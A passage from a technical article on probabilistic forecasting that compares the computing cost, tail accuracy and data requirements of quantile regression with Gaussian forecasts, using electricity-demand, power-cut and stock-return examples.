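3. Merge all the "well above" observations into one artificial observation and all the "well below" ones into another. This is legitimate because pinball loss is a straight line on each side of zero, so the losses in each group add up to the loss of a single point.
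4. Solve the small problem that remains, check the guesses, and repeat with any wrongly guessed observations put back.

Solving the reduced problem gives the same answer as solving the full one. With 50,000 observations and 20 coefficients, the default settings described by Chernozhukov and colleagues leave about 8,000 observations in the final problem. Portnoy and Koenker reported speeds 10 to 100 times those of simplex methods on large problems. Their theoretical results suggest that median regression can be faster than least squares with enough observations and few predictors.

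Chernozhukov and colleagues noticed that a forecaster who wants 99 levels can skip the subsample. The fitted 0.50 quantile is already a good guess for the 0.51 quantile, good enough that only about 3,000 of the 50,000 observations need to stay. This is still exact. They also proposed a faster approximation, which moves from one level to the next with a single Newton step. Without predictors, the step is

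new quantile = old quantile + (new level − share of observations below the old quantile) / density at the old quantile

For the demand forecast with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the 0.90 quantile is 112.82 and the density there is 0.01755. Dividing the 0.01 increase in probability by this density gives a step of 0.57, so the estimated 0.91 quantile is 113.39. The true value is 113.41. The approximation gets worse in the tails, where the density changes quickly relative to its size. The same calculation from the 0.98 quantile gives an estimate of 122.6 for the 0.99 quantile, whose true value is 123.3.

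These are the average times that Chernozhukov and colleagues measured for all 99 percentiles with 20 coefficients:

| Method | 1,000 observations | 50,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex, each level separately | 9.0 s | 1,084 s |
| Reusing the neighbouring level, exact | 0.85 s | 31 s |
| One Newton step per level, approximate | 0.45 s | 8.3 s |

At the speeds in the middle column, one daily update for 24 hours takes 3.6 minutes by simplex and 20 seconds with exact reuse. Over the whole test period of the electricity study, the updates take 4.6 days by simplex and about 10 hours with exact reuse. The Newton version would be risky here, because it converged in only 75% of simulated samples with 1,000 observations. With 5,000 or more observations, it almost always converged and was about as accurate as the exact method.

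The savings are most valuable for bootstrapping, which means refitting the model to many resampled datasets to see how much the estimates vary. Chernozhukov and colleagues computed 91 quantiles of birth weight from 2.2 million births, with 100 bootstrap replications, in about 30 minutes on a laptop. They estimated that the standard commands in the statistics package Stata would take more than two months.

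### Smoothing, streaming and graphics processors

When a dataset has many rows and many predictors, even one linear program may be impractical to solve. He, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Quantile Regression with Large-Scale Inference*, give the example of monthly returns on US stocks, with 2 million training rows and 920 predictors. The raw table alone takes up about 15 gigabytes, and they warn that the standard interior-point solver may run out of memory or take too long on a personal computer.

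Gradient methods need much less memory, but they work poorly on pinball loss, whose slope jumps at zero and is constant on either side. He and colleagues therefore smooth the loss over a band of width h on each side of the line, a method they call conquer. In the simplest version with h = 2 GWh, an outcome 1 GWh below the line counts as three quarters below it and one quarter above. The smoothed loss has curvature, which a gradient method can use to set its step size, and it stays convex, so it has no false minima. Smoothing adds a small bias proportional to h². They narrow the band as the sample grows, until the bias is negligible next to the sampling error.

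A method that reads each row only once can be even faster. *Finite-Sample Distribution Theory and Efficient Large-Scale Inference for Online Quantile Regression* (2026) reports that a one-pass stochastic gradient method ran more than 100 times faster than both conquer and the quantile regression in statsmodels, a Python package. Computing its confidence intervals took a fortieth to a fiftieth as long as conquer's bootstrap. The gap widened with the sample size, and some of the tests on confidence intervals used millions of rows. I doubt one pass over 1,456 days would give precise coefficients.

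The time needed to fit quantile regression with a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero, depends heavily on the algorithm. *A Pathwise Coordinate Descent Algorithm for LASSO Penalized Quantile Regression* (2025) reports that, in tests with up to 2,000 predictors, a linear-programming method took 3,194 seconds, or 1,141 with a rule for stopping early. *Adaptive Sparse Group Lasso Penalized Quantile Regression via Dual ADMM* (2026) tests a related penalty with 500 or 1,000 predictors. Its algorithm, which splits the problem into simple pieces and updates them in turn, took 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per quantile level, while two other algorithms took 0.16 to 7.1 seconds.

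Linear programs aren't needed when everyone in a group shares the same predictors. Sorting the group's outcomes gives every quantile at once, and ordinary regression can relate those quantiles to the predictors. *IV regression with distribution-valued outcomes* (2026) uses this method for 100 groups of 200 people. The method took 7 milliseconds to compute 19 quantile levels, compared with 5.4 seconds for one that runs quantile regressions within each group.

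Graphics processors (GPUs) have sped up general-purpose solvers, mainly on big problems. *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (2025) found average speed-ups of more than 10 times for large instances at medium precision and about 3 times at high precision. *cuPDQPx* (2026) presents a solver for quadratic programs, a class that includes linear ones. On the paper's largest synthetic problems, the new solver averaged 1.1 seconds, while an older solver, SCS, averaged 13 seconds on a GPU and 111 on an ordinary processor. Neither paper tested quantile regression. A fit with 1,456 rows is too small to use a GPU fully, so the electricity forecaster would gain more from spreading the 2,376 independent problems over several ordinary processor cores.

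The levels can no longer be fitted separately if the forecaster wants to rule out quantile crossing during fitting. Ruas, Street and Fernandes (2020), in *A Multi-Quantile Regression Time Series Model with Interquantile Lipschitz Regularization*, estimate all levels in one linear program, with a constraint for every training observation and every neighbouring pair of levels. For the 1,456 days and 99 levels, that would be 142,688 constraints for each hour of the day, in addition to the pinball losses.

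### Trees

A regression tree splits the data repeatedly, for example into days above and below 30 °C, and forecasts from the training outcomes in the final group, or leaf. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, each correcting the ones before it. The correction depends on the gradient of the loss, and for pinball loss the gradient depends on τ. Trees built for the 0.9 quantile therefore can't be reused for the 0.1 quantile, and the usual approach is to train a separate model for each level. With 500 rounds of boosting, a Gaussian model that grows one tree for the mean and one for the spread in each round has 1,000 trees. Ninety-nine quantile models, with one tree per round, have 49,500 trees in total, and the forecaster has to train, store and run them all.

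A quantile regression forest needs to be trained only once to supply any quantile. Like an ordinary random forest, it grows many trees independently on random parts of the data, normally with splits that reduce squared error. But it keeps the outcomes in each leaf instead of only their average, which takes more memory. The quantiles it produces can't cross. Because the splits are chosen for differences in the mean, the forest can miss differences in spread. If demand averages 100 GWh on both mild and hot days but varies much more on the hot ones, splitting on temperature hardly reduces the squared error, so the forest may not make that split.

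Splitting on pinball loss fixes that but takes more computation. In *Efficient Distributional Regression Trees Learning Algorithms for Calibrated Non-Parametric Probabilistic Forecasts*, Duchemin and Obozinski (2026) grow one tree whose splits are shared by M quantile levels. Finding a split among n observations and d predictors takes time of order M·d·n log n. This is no faster than growing M separate trees, but memory use no longer grows with M.

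Their second algorithm splits on the CRPS and removes M from the running time. For a leaf that forecasts with its own outcomes, the average CRPS is half the average distance between two outcomes drawn from the leaf. To test every split point, the algorithm adds observations one at a time and needs the total distance from each new outcome to the earlier ones. Suppose 3 joins 1, 2, 4 and 10. The two smaller outcomes sum to 3 and the two larger ones sum to 14, so the total distance is (2×3 − 3) + (14 − 2×3) = 11. The algorithm needs only the rank of the new outcome and two running sums, which suitable data structures can supply in about log n operations. The time per split is then of order d·n log n, as for an ordinary regression tree with sorting. In their timings, the time to compute every score from scratch grew as n to the power 2.55.

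Sharing splits also seems to improve accuracy. Duchemin and Obozinski compared a forest of 100 trees that share splits across 19 levels with separate forests of five trees for each level, 95 trees in total. The shared forest had the lower CRPS on all six datasets, by 37% on one and by 6% to 12% on four others. Five trees is a very small forest, so the result mostly shows how separate forests perform when limited to about the same total number of trees as the shared one.

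### Neural networks

In a neural network, the quantile levels share every layer except the last, called the output head. If the layer before the head has width w, each output adds w weights and one constant. The table lists parameter counts for three illustrative networks. The small one has 50 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units. The large one has 10 million parameters before the head, and its last hidden layer has 512 units.

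| Network | Gaussian head | 9 levels | 99 levels | Growth of whole network, Gaussian to 99 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one step ahead | 130 | 585 | 6,435 | 83% |
| Large, one step at a time | 1,026 | 4,617 | 50,787 | 0.5% |
| Large, 24 steps at once | 24,624 | 110,808 | 1,218,888 | 12% |

The 83% increase is only about 6,300 extra multiplications per forecast, which take microseconds. In the large network, the head accounts for a negligible share of the computation unless it has to produce many steps from one internal vector. Nine levels add at most 6% to the computation in any of these networks.

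The loss function can affect training time much more than the output head does. Training on the Gaussian likelihood can stall, which pinball loss avoids, so a quantile network may well need less computing to train.

### After training

Once the model is running, the forecaster has to store and send its output. Suppose an electricity supplier forecasts the hourly demand of 100,000 customers for the next 24 hours, using four bytes per number. That makes 2.4 million forecasts a day.

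| Numbers per forecast | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 19 MB | 7 GB |
| 9 | 86 MB | 32 GB |
| 23 | 221 MB | 81 GB |
| 99 | 950 MB | 347 GB |

An ordinary hard drive can hold years of the largest version, but weather centres have far more data to handle. A global grid with quarter-degree spacing has about a million points, so 10 variables at 60 lead times make about 620 million forecasts per run. Each run takes up 5 GB if every forecast is stored as a Gaussian, or 247 GB if it is stored as 99 quantiles. Centres run these forecasts several times a day and also have to send the data to users.

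Prediction time depends on the model. A linear model with 14 coefficients needs 28 multiplications for a mean and a spread and 1,386 for 99 quantiles, and both take negligible time. Running 49,500 boosted trees instead of 1,000 can matter for a service that has to answer within milliseconds. A quantile regression forest runs no extra trees, but it has to gather and sort the outcomes from all the leaves it reaches.

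The last table gives rough estimates of the computing needed to fit 99 quantiles, relative to a Gaussian forecast. The estimates for linear models assume that an interior-point fit and a Gaussian fit with varying spread both take 20 steps, and that each step takes as much computing as one least-squares fit.

| Model type | Cost of 99 quantiles (Gaussian = 1) |
|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian with constant spread | about 2,000, or 120 with one Newton step per level |
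| Linear, Gaussian with varying spread | about 100, or 6 with one Newton step per level |
| Boosted trees, one model per level | about 50 |
| Quantile regression forest | about 1, with more memory |
| Neural network with a shared body | 1.005 to 1.8, by parameter count |

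## What goes wrong with a Gaussian forecast when errors are not Gaussian?

Maximum likelihood gives sensible estimates of a Gaussian forecast's mean and variance even when the errors are far from Gaussian. But quantiles computed from those estimates can be wrong, because the calculation assumes Gaussian errors.

Suppose the outcome Y has some unknown true distribution. The expected log score of a Gaussian forecast is

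½ log(2πσ²) + [Var(Y) + (E(Y) − μ)²] / (2σ²)

The expected negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian forecast N(μ, σ²) depends on the true distribution of Y only through its mean and variance. It is lowest when μ = E(Y) and σ² = Var(Y), even if the true distribution is skewed, bounded or two-peaked. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, note that this score is, up to constants, the Dawid–Sebastiani score. That score depends only on a forecast's mean and variance, so it can't distinguish two forecasts that share both, however much their tails differ.

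A Gaussian likelihood has an advantage for anyone who only wants the variance. *Non-Gaussian Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of GARCH Models* (2010) explains that it can still lead to the right GARCH coefficients when the errors are far from normal. A likelihood based on a heavy-tailed distribution can give much more precise estimates, but they generally converge to the wrong values if the errors follow some other distribution.

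A mean and a variance do not determine a distribution's quantiles. If demand has mean 100 GWh and standard deviation 10 GWh, its 0.9 quantile could lie anywhere from 96.7 to 130 GWh, depending on the shape of the distribution. A Gaussian forecast puts it at 112.8 GWh. More data brings the fitted mean and standard deviation closer to the truth, but the quantiles stay wrong because the assumed shape is wrong. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) note more generally in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that parametric forecasts estimate their parameters very efficiently when the assumed family is right but lose that advantage when it is wrong.

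### Heavy tails

Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom looks like a bell curve with a taller peak and much heavier tails. (More degrees of freedom mean lighter tails, and with a few hundred the curve is practically normal.) Its variance is 3, so a normal distribution fitted by likelihood to plenty of such errors has a standard deviation of √3. An interval that extends z of these standard deviations on each side of the mean contains a share of the outcomes equal to

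(2/π) [ z / (1 + z²) + arctan z ]

For the 80% interval, z is 1.28 and the share is 88.7%. The errors in the table have a standard deviation of 10 GWh after rescaling, as in the demand example.

| Stated coverage | Gaussian interval | Correct interval | Actual coverage of the Gaussian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±6.7 | ±4.4 | 67.3% |
| 80% | ±12.8 | ±9.5 | 88.7% |
| 95% | ±19.6 | ±18.4 | 95.7% |
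| 99% | ±25.8 | ±33.7 | 97.9% |
| 99.9% | ±32.9 | ±74.6 | 98.9% |

The Gaussian is too wide in the middle and too narrow in the far tail. A few very large errors account for much of the variance, and a Gaussian can match that variance only by widening everywhere. Its intervals cover too many outcomes up to the 96% interval and too few from the 97% interval onward, so a forecaster who checks only the 95% interval sees almost nothing wrong. Over 1,000 days, chance moves the measured coverage of the 95% interval by about 0.7 percentage points, which is as large as the error in its coverage. Demand falls outside the 99.9% interval about four days a year, when it should do so once every two or three years.

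A coarse PIT histogram can hide errors in the far tails. With ten bins, the lowest and highest each hold 5.7% of the values instead of 10%, so the histogram is hump-shaped, as it would be if the forecast were too wide. Narrowing the forecast in response makes the far tails even less accurate. With 100 bins, the tail error is visible because the outermost bin on each side holds 1.4% of the values instead of 1%, while the next bin holds only 0.5%.

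RiskMetrics, a method from the bank J. P. Morgan, estimates each day's standard deviation from recent returns and multiplies it by a normal quantile to get the value at risk, a loss that the portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. Pafka and Kondor, in *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets*, tested it on the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average from August 1996 to August 2000. Losses exceeded the 5% limit on 4.7% of days, but they exceeded the 1% limit on 1.4% of days, or 40% too often. If returns followed a t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, normal limits based on the correct standard deviation would be exceeded at almost the same rates, 4.6% and 1.4%. Pafka and Kondor conclude that RiskMetrics had a good reputation for value at risk mostly because it was used at the 95% level, which corresponds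 to the 5% limit, while regulators required 99%.

### Skew

Suppose the length of a power cut, in hours, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and therefore standard deviation 1. Short cuts are the most common, none has a negative length, and a few last much longer than the average. The fitted normal has the same mean and standard deviation.

| Quantile level | Correct quantile | Gaussian quantile | Share of outcomes below the Gaussian quantile |
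|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −0.28 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 63.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.28 | 89.8% |
| 0.95 | 3.00 | 2.64 | 92.9% |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 3.33 | 96.4% |

The Gaussian 0.1 quantile is negative, so no power cut is shorter than it. About 3.6% of cuts last longer than the Gaussian 0.99 quantile, more than three times the intended 1%. The 0.9 quantile is almost exactly right, by coincidence.

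Interval coverage can hide these problems. The Gaussian 95% interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96 hours and contains 94.8% of the outcomes, but all of the misses are above it, at about twice the intended rate of 2.5% for that side. An engineer planning battery backup cares only about the long power cuts, so misses should be counted separately on each side.

### Limits, zeros and two peaks

The same fitted normal gives a 16% probability to power cuts of negative length. Mayer and colleagues move the probability of negative values onto zero in their solar forecasts, which makes sense because a solar plant often produces exactly nothing. Doing the same for power cuts would remove the negative lengths but give a 16% chance to a cut of exactly zero hours, which never happens.

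When many outcomes are exactly zero, a normal distribution fits poorly in the middle as well as in the tails. Suppose a shop sells none of a product on 70% of days and 10 units on the other 30%. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 4.6, so the 80% interval runs from −2.9 to 8.9 and misses every day with a sale. Quantiles can describe this demand exactly, because every quantile up to the 0.7 level is 0 and every higher one is 10. Such intermittent demand was a major difficulty in the M5 Uncertainty Competition, in which nearly 900 teams forecast nine quantiles of retail sales. Buchweitz and colleagues note that many of the best teams predicted the quantiles directly with boosted trees.

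When the true distribution has two peaks, a Gaussian forecast's intervals can contain far too few or far too many outcomes. For example, wind turbines shut down in very strong winds. Before a storm, a wind farm might be equally likely to produce about 10% of its capacity, if most turbines shut down, or about 90%, if they don't. If output has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in each case, the fitted normal has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 40 points. Its most likely value, 50%, almost never occurs. Its 50% interval, from 23% to 77%, contains almost no outcomes, and its 80% interval, from −1% to 101%, contains almost all of them.

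Quantile forecasts represent this two-peaked distribution better. The median is also nearly useless here, because almost any value between the peaks has about half the probability below it, but the 0.4 and 0.6 quantiles, 12.5 and 87.5, show the gap.

### Is the shape wrong, or only the spread?

Heavy tails in a record of past errors don't prove that the normal shape is wrong. The errors on mild and hot days were each normal, with standard deviations of 3 and 20 GWh, but the pooled errors had a kurtosis of 5.7. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardised errors. It is 3 for a normal distribution, and higher values indicate heavier tails.

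Student's t distribution is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances. With 3 degrees of freedom, for example, each draw is a normal draw with mean zero whose variance is 3 divided by the sum of three squared standard normal draws. A histogram of pooled errors therefore can't distinguish a wrong shape from a wrong spread. If something known in advance, such as temperature, predicts the spread, the right forecast is a Gaussian whose width depends on it. Otherwise, the predictive distribution has heavy tails, and a Gaussian of any width will be wrong.

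*The Origin of Fat Tails* (2013) argues that a single Gaussian fits financial returns poorly mostly because their spread changes. It finds that returns are close to normal at any given level of market stress, and that fat tails appear because a chronological record mixes periods of different stress. Its framework gives a probability of 1.3 in 10,000 for a return between −3% and −2.5%, while a single normal with fixed mean and spread gives 3.8 in 100 million.

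If errors are Gaussian but their spread changes from day to day, dividing each error by a correct forecast of that day's standard deviation gives ratios that follow a standard normal distribution. Pafka and Kondor effectively ran this test on stock returns using RiskMetrics, which re-estimates the standard deviation every day from an average of past squared returns in which each day counts 6% less than the day after it. The ratios still had moderately heavy tails, about like a t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom. Following the spread from day to day therefore probably removes part of the problem in stock returns but not all of it. The test isn't conclusive, because an estimate of volatility from past returns is never exactly right, and its errors also produce heavy-tailed ratios.

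A forecaster should still correct the spread first. A fixed-width t distribution would fit the pooled errors from mild and hot days better than a fixed-width Gaussian, but its width would still be wrong on both kinds of day.

### Likelihood and CRPS disagree

Fitting a Gaussian by minimum CRPS underestimates the standard deviation when errors are heavy-tailed, because extreme outcomes have only a bounded influence on the fit. At the CRPS optimum, the gradient for σ averages to zero, which means that the average of exp(−z²/2) equals 1/√2, with z = (y − μ)/σ. This condition gives the true standard deviation for normal errors, but it doesn't match the variance in general.

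For the t-distributed demand errors, the CRPS fit has a standard deviation of 7.2 GWh, while the likelihood fit has 10.

| Stated coverage | Likelihood fit (σ = 10) | CRPS fit (σ = 7.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| 80% | 88.7% | 79.3% |
| 95% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
| 99% | 97.9% | 95.1% |
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 97.4% |

The CRPS fit is much better than the likelihood fit up to the 80% interval and worse from the 95% interval outwards. Neither gets every interval right, because no single width can. Judging the fits by average CRPS would give a forecaster little reason to worry about the tails. The CRPS fit scores only 0.3% worse than the perfect forecast, compared with 2.6% for the likelihood fit, even though one outcome in twenty falls outside the CRPS fit's 99% interval.

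The log score and CRPS also rank incorrect forecasts differently. Suppose demand is normal with a standard deviation of 10 GWh, and two forecasters have the right mean but report standard deviations of 20 and 5 GWh. On the log score, the wide forecast scores 0.32 worse than the true distribution and the narrow one 0.81 worse. On CRPS, the wide forecast scores 0.92 GWh worse and the narrow one 0.46 GWh worse. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that CRPS always penalises overstating a distribution's scale by a given factor more than understating it by the same factor, whatever the distribution's shape. The log score usually does the opposite, including for the normal distribution, but not for every family.

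The choice of scoring rule changed the rankings of ten leading teams that forecast weekly COVID-19 deaths in US states. When their forecasts were rescored, the four teams with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on average under the log score than under CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places lower.

Gebetsberger and colleagues compared Gaussian regressions fitted by maximum likelihood and by minimum CRPS, which predicted temperatures at 11 places in central Europe from a 50-member weather ensemble. At an Alpine station, the PIT histogram of the likelihood fit for the next day had a hump in the middle, so the forecast was too wide. The CRPS fit was sharper and better calibrated in the middle, but its histogram had higher peaks near the two ends. For some lead times, the 90% intervals from the likelihood fit contained too many outcomes and those from the CRPS fit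 too few. This matches the table above and shows that minimum CRPS is more robust to a wrong shape only in the middle of the distribution.

At the Alpine station, replacing the normal distribution with a Student's t made the likelihood and CRPS fits nearly identical and the histogram nearly flat. Across 311 combinations of place and lead time, the t distribution improved the log score of the likelihood fit in 97% of cases and the CRPS of the CRPS fit in 80%. The fitted t distributions typically had about 9 degrees of freedom, so their tails were only moderately heavy. At one lead time the t distribution's tails were too heavy, and a logistic distribution, whose tails are between those of the normal and the t, did better.

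They also simulated errors from a logistic distribution whose spread depended on the ensemble's spread, and fitted Gaussians to 5,000 observations at a time. Both methods correctly estimated how fast the spread of the errors grows with the spread of the ensemble, and differed only in their estimates of its overall level. In that simulation, then, the wrong shape widened or narrowed every forecast by the same factor, but did not change which days the regression identified as more uncertain.

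### How much does the shape matter for stock returns?

He and Zhang (2026), in *Heads, Not Backbones*, measured the gain from a better shape on 1,832 monthly returns of the S&P 500 index, from 1871 to 2023. The kurtosis of these returns is about 6. They trained four neural networks (TimesNet, DLinear, N-BEATS and iTransformer) with three output heads each:

- The point head gives one number per horizon. For scoring, they added a normal distribution with a fixed width, taken from the training errors.
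- The Gaussian head gives a mean and a standard deviation.
- The mixture head gives a weighted sum of four normal distributions, which can have heavy tails, skew or several peaks.

They tested forecasts for 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead on five successive periods, and then repeated the experiment on four daily series. The table shows the average improvement in CRPS over TimesNet with a point head, so negative numbers are worse than that baseline. (The VIX is an index of expected stock market volatility.)

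| Series | Point head | Gaussian head | Mixture head |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 returns, monthly | −0.09% | +1.18% | +3.59% |
| S&P 500 returns, daily | +0.02% | +0.48% | +0.97% |
| VIX, daily | −0.08% | −24.40% | +3.84% |
| 10-year US Treasury yield, daily | −2.05% | −4.72% | −0.62% |
| Euro–dollar exchange rate returns, daily | 0.00% | −6.96% | −0.06% |

On monthly returns, the mixture beat the single Gaussian by about 2.4 points. Ignoring heavy tails could plausibly explain this gap, which is close to the 2.6% that a likelihood-fitted Gaussian loses to the perfect forecast when errors follow a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The mixture did better for every network at every horizon, and the difference was statistically significant in 12 of the 16 cases, though each test used only five periods. The gain varied over time. With TimesNet it reached 13.9% for 12-month forecasts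 during the 1970s, but the mixture was 5.3% worse than the Gaussian for one-month forecasts around the 2008 financial crisis.

Coverage of the 90% interval was similar and mostly acceptable for both, ranging from 88% to 96% for the Gaussian heads and from 88% to 93% for the mixtures. At the 0.05 quantile, the mixture's pinball loss one month ahead was 4.5% lower than the Gaussian's. At the 0.01 quantile, its loss was 7% higher than that of the point head with its fixed-width normal. He and Zhang attribute this to the mixture's tails, which eventually fall off as fast as those of its widest component. But the five test periods have 128 months each, so only about six returns in total should fall below that quantile, too few to judge by.

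The Gaussian head's failure on the VIX, which looks like the clearest case against the Gaussian, seems to come mostly from training on the Gaussian likelihood and less from the normal shape of the forecast. He and Zhang attribute it to the index's sudden upward spikes, which a single bell curve can't represent. But in their own table, the point head, which also uses a normal distribution but with a fixed width, lost almost nothing on the VIX. The Gaussian head's mean was much less accurate. On average its squared error was almost four times that of a forecast that repeats the last observed value, while the point head's was only 2% higher than that forecast's. The Gaussian likelihood lets extreme outcomes strongly affect the mean, and the Huber loss that trained the point head limits their effect.

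On Treasury yields and the euro–dollar rate, no head improved on average on the baseline, a point forecast with a fixed-width normal. The mixture still beat the Gaussian head, by 4 and 7 points. He and Zhang suggest that these series follow policy targets and have no distinct crisis mode for a mixture to capture. Since the baseline is itself a Gaussian forecast, these results are little evidence against the normal shape, but they show that a network can do worse by learning a spread than by keeping it constant.

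### Where a Gaussian is good enough

Many decisions use only the middle of the distribution, and a Gaussian can be adequate for them even when its tails are wrong. For example, the CRPS fit's 80% interval covers 79.3% of heavy-tailed outcomes. This does not hold for decisions that depend on rare events. The French grid operator requires that the probability of emergency measures, such as cutting off customers, stay below 1% in each week, so the utility EDF has to manage its risk at the 1% quantile. For that reason alone, Gogonel, Collet and Bar-Hen (2013), in *Improving the calibration of the best member method using quantile regression*, rule out Gaussian methods for EDF's temperature forecasts without testing them.

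A Gaussian forecast also works well for sums and averages of many independent effects, because the central limit theorem makes them approximately normal. One exponential outcome exceeds the Gaussian 0.99 quantile 3.6% of the time, instead of 1%. The sum of 10 independent exponential outcomes exceeds it 2.2% of the time, and the sum of 100 about 1.4%. The far tail converges slowly, but the middle of the distribution gets close to normal much sooner.

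Ben Taieb, Huser and colleagues (2016), in *Forecasting Uncertainty in Electricity Smart Meter Data by Boosting Additive Quantile Regression*, compared quantile and normal forecasts on half-hourly readings from 3,639 Irish homes. They used 12 months of data to fit boosted models for 21 quantiles and similar models for the mean and variance of a normal distribution, then forecast up to a day ahead over the next five months. For 1,000 individual homes, the quantile forecasts had the lower (better) CRPS, and the normal forecasts were too narrow. For 100 series that each summed the readings of 1,000 randomly chosen homes, the normal forecasts had the lower CRPS, and the quantile forecasts were too wide.

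The central limit theorem requires effects to be mostly independent, and these homes came unusually close to meeting that condition because their meters didn't record heating or cooling. The weather, which moves every home's demand at once, therefore had little influence. In a region with air conditioning, a wrong temperature forecast shifts the demand of a million homes in the same direction, and adding more homes doesn't average out the error. The errors in total demand then take on the shape of the temperature errors.

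Finally, a forecaster can transform the outcome, fit the Gaussian to the transformed values, and transform its quantiles back. This works for any increasing function, because it keeps the outcomes in the same order. The mean doesn't carry over. For example, if the logarithm of the outcome is normal, transforming its mean back gives the median of the outcome. For the power cuts, taking the cube root is enough. The cube roots have mean 0.893 and standard deviation 0.325, so the Gaussian's 0.99 quantile is 1.648, or 4.48 hours after cubing. About 1.1% of power cuts last longer than that, compared with 3.6% for the Gaussian fitted to the untransformed durations. At the low end, the new 0.1 quantile is positive, and 10.3% of cuts are shorter than it.

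The right transformation is easy to find when the distribution is known, as it is here. For the individual homes, Ben Taieb and colleagues took square roots before fitting the normal distribution, but the quantile forecasts still performed better. Their data had many readings close to zero. If a large share of outcomes is exactly zero, no transformation can make the distribution normal, because equal outcomes stay equal under any function.

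## How much data does freedom from a fixed shape cost?

When errors are normal, estimating a 0.9 quantile directly takes about 1.6 times as many observations as computing it equally precisely from a fitted mean and standard deviation. The 0.99 quantile takes 3.8 times as many, and the 0.999 quantile about 15 times. When errors aren't normal, the Gaussian quantile has a bias that more data can't remove, so with enough observations the directly estimated quantile is usually more accurate. That can take 25 observations or 15,000, depending on the quantile level and the number of predictors.

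### The variance of each estimate

Start with a forecast that has no predictors. The Gaussian quantile is the estimated mean plus z times the estimated standard deviation, where z is the standard normal quantile (1.28 at level 0.9). With n normal observations, the estimated mean has variance σ²/n and the estimated standard deviation has variance of about σ²/(2n). The two errors are independent, so the variance of the Gaussian quantile is

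σ² (1 + z²/2) / n

Ohuma and Altman (2018), in *Design and other methodological considerations*, use this formula to plan studies for fetal growth charts, which show doctors whether a fetus is unusually small or large for its age. The standard error of the 97.5th centile is 0.08 standard deviations with 500 fetuses and 0.03 with 4,000.

A free quantile depends on counting. The share of n observations that fall below the true τ-quantile varies from sample to sample, with variance τ(1 − τ)/n. Dividing an error in that share by the density f at the quantile turns it into an error in GWh. Where observations are sparse, the estimate has to move a long way to pass the same share of them. So the variance of the free quantile in large samples is

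τ(1 − τ) / (n f²)

The demand example has normal errors with a standard deviation of 10 GWh and 1,000 observations. The share of observations below the true 0.9 quantile has a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. Dividing this by the density there, 0.0175 per GWh, gives a standard error of 0.54 GWh for the estimated quantile. The table compares other levels.

| Level | Standard error, free quantile | Standard error, Gaussian quantile | Ratio of variances |
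|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 GWh | 0.32 GWh | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 GWh | 0.43 GWh | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 GWh | 0.49 GWh | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 1.18 GWh | 0.61 GWh | 3.8 |
| 0.999 | 2.97 GWh | 0.76 GWh | 15 |

Both variances shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the last column also shows how many times as much data the free quantile needs for the same precision. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) gives the inverse of the ratio in the first row, reporting that for normal data the median is 63.7% as efficient as the mean, which amounts to throwing away 36.3% of the observations.

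The ratio grows in the tail because the Gaussian forecast uses the value of every observation to estimate every quantile. A day with demand of 95 helps determine the mean and standard deviation, and therefore the 0.99 quantile. When the 0.99 quantile is estimated without a fixed shape, that day counts only as one more observation below it, and only about ten of the 1,000 observations lie above it. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* describes the same trade-off for medical tests.

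The last row of the table is optimistic, since the formula assumes many observations above the quantile and only one in 1,000 should exceed the 0.999 quantile. Even at 0.99, the formula needs a lot of data to be reliable. *Evaluating the Precision of Estimators of Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2011) found that estimates of the 99% value at risk from 250 or 500 observations were clearly not normally distributed, and it warns against building confidence intervals on the large-sample theory.

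Changing the loss can reduce the variance, but the estimate then targets a different quantile. *Robust Interpolated Quantile Estimators* (Maanan, Dermoune and colleagues, 2026) adds a squared-error term with weight h to the pinball loss, which pulls the estimate towards the mean m. The minimiser q solves F(q) + h(q − m) = τ. For normal demand measured in standard deviations, with τ = 0.9 and h = 0.1, the solution is 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 0.81 quantile. The paper reports variance reductions of up to 57% for some distributions, but a forecaster who wanted the 0.9 quantile would get a more precise estimate of a different one. In the paper's regression experiments, a related penalty helped only near the median.

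### When the free quantile overtakes the Gaussian

The average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. A rough break-even point between the two methods is the sample size at which the variance of the quantile estimated without a fixed shape equals the squared bias of the Gaussian estimate.

If errors follow Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 10 GWh, the correct 0.9 quantile is 9.46 GWh above the mean. The Gaussian quantile is 12.82 GWh above the mean, so its squared bias is 3.36² = 11.3. The density at the correct quantile is 0.0177 per GWh, so a quantile estimated from n observations without assuming a shape has a variance of 0.09/(0.0177² n), or about 286/n. This variance equals the Gaussian's squared bias when n is about 25.

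| Level | Correct quantile (GWh above the mean) | Gaussian quantile | Break-even sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 12.8 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 13.6 | 16.4 | 94 |
| 0.975 | 18.4 | 19.6 | 1,470 |
| 0.98 | 20.1 | 20.5 | 16,500 |
| 0.99 | 26.2 | 23.3 | 1,080 |

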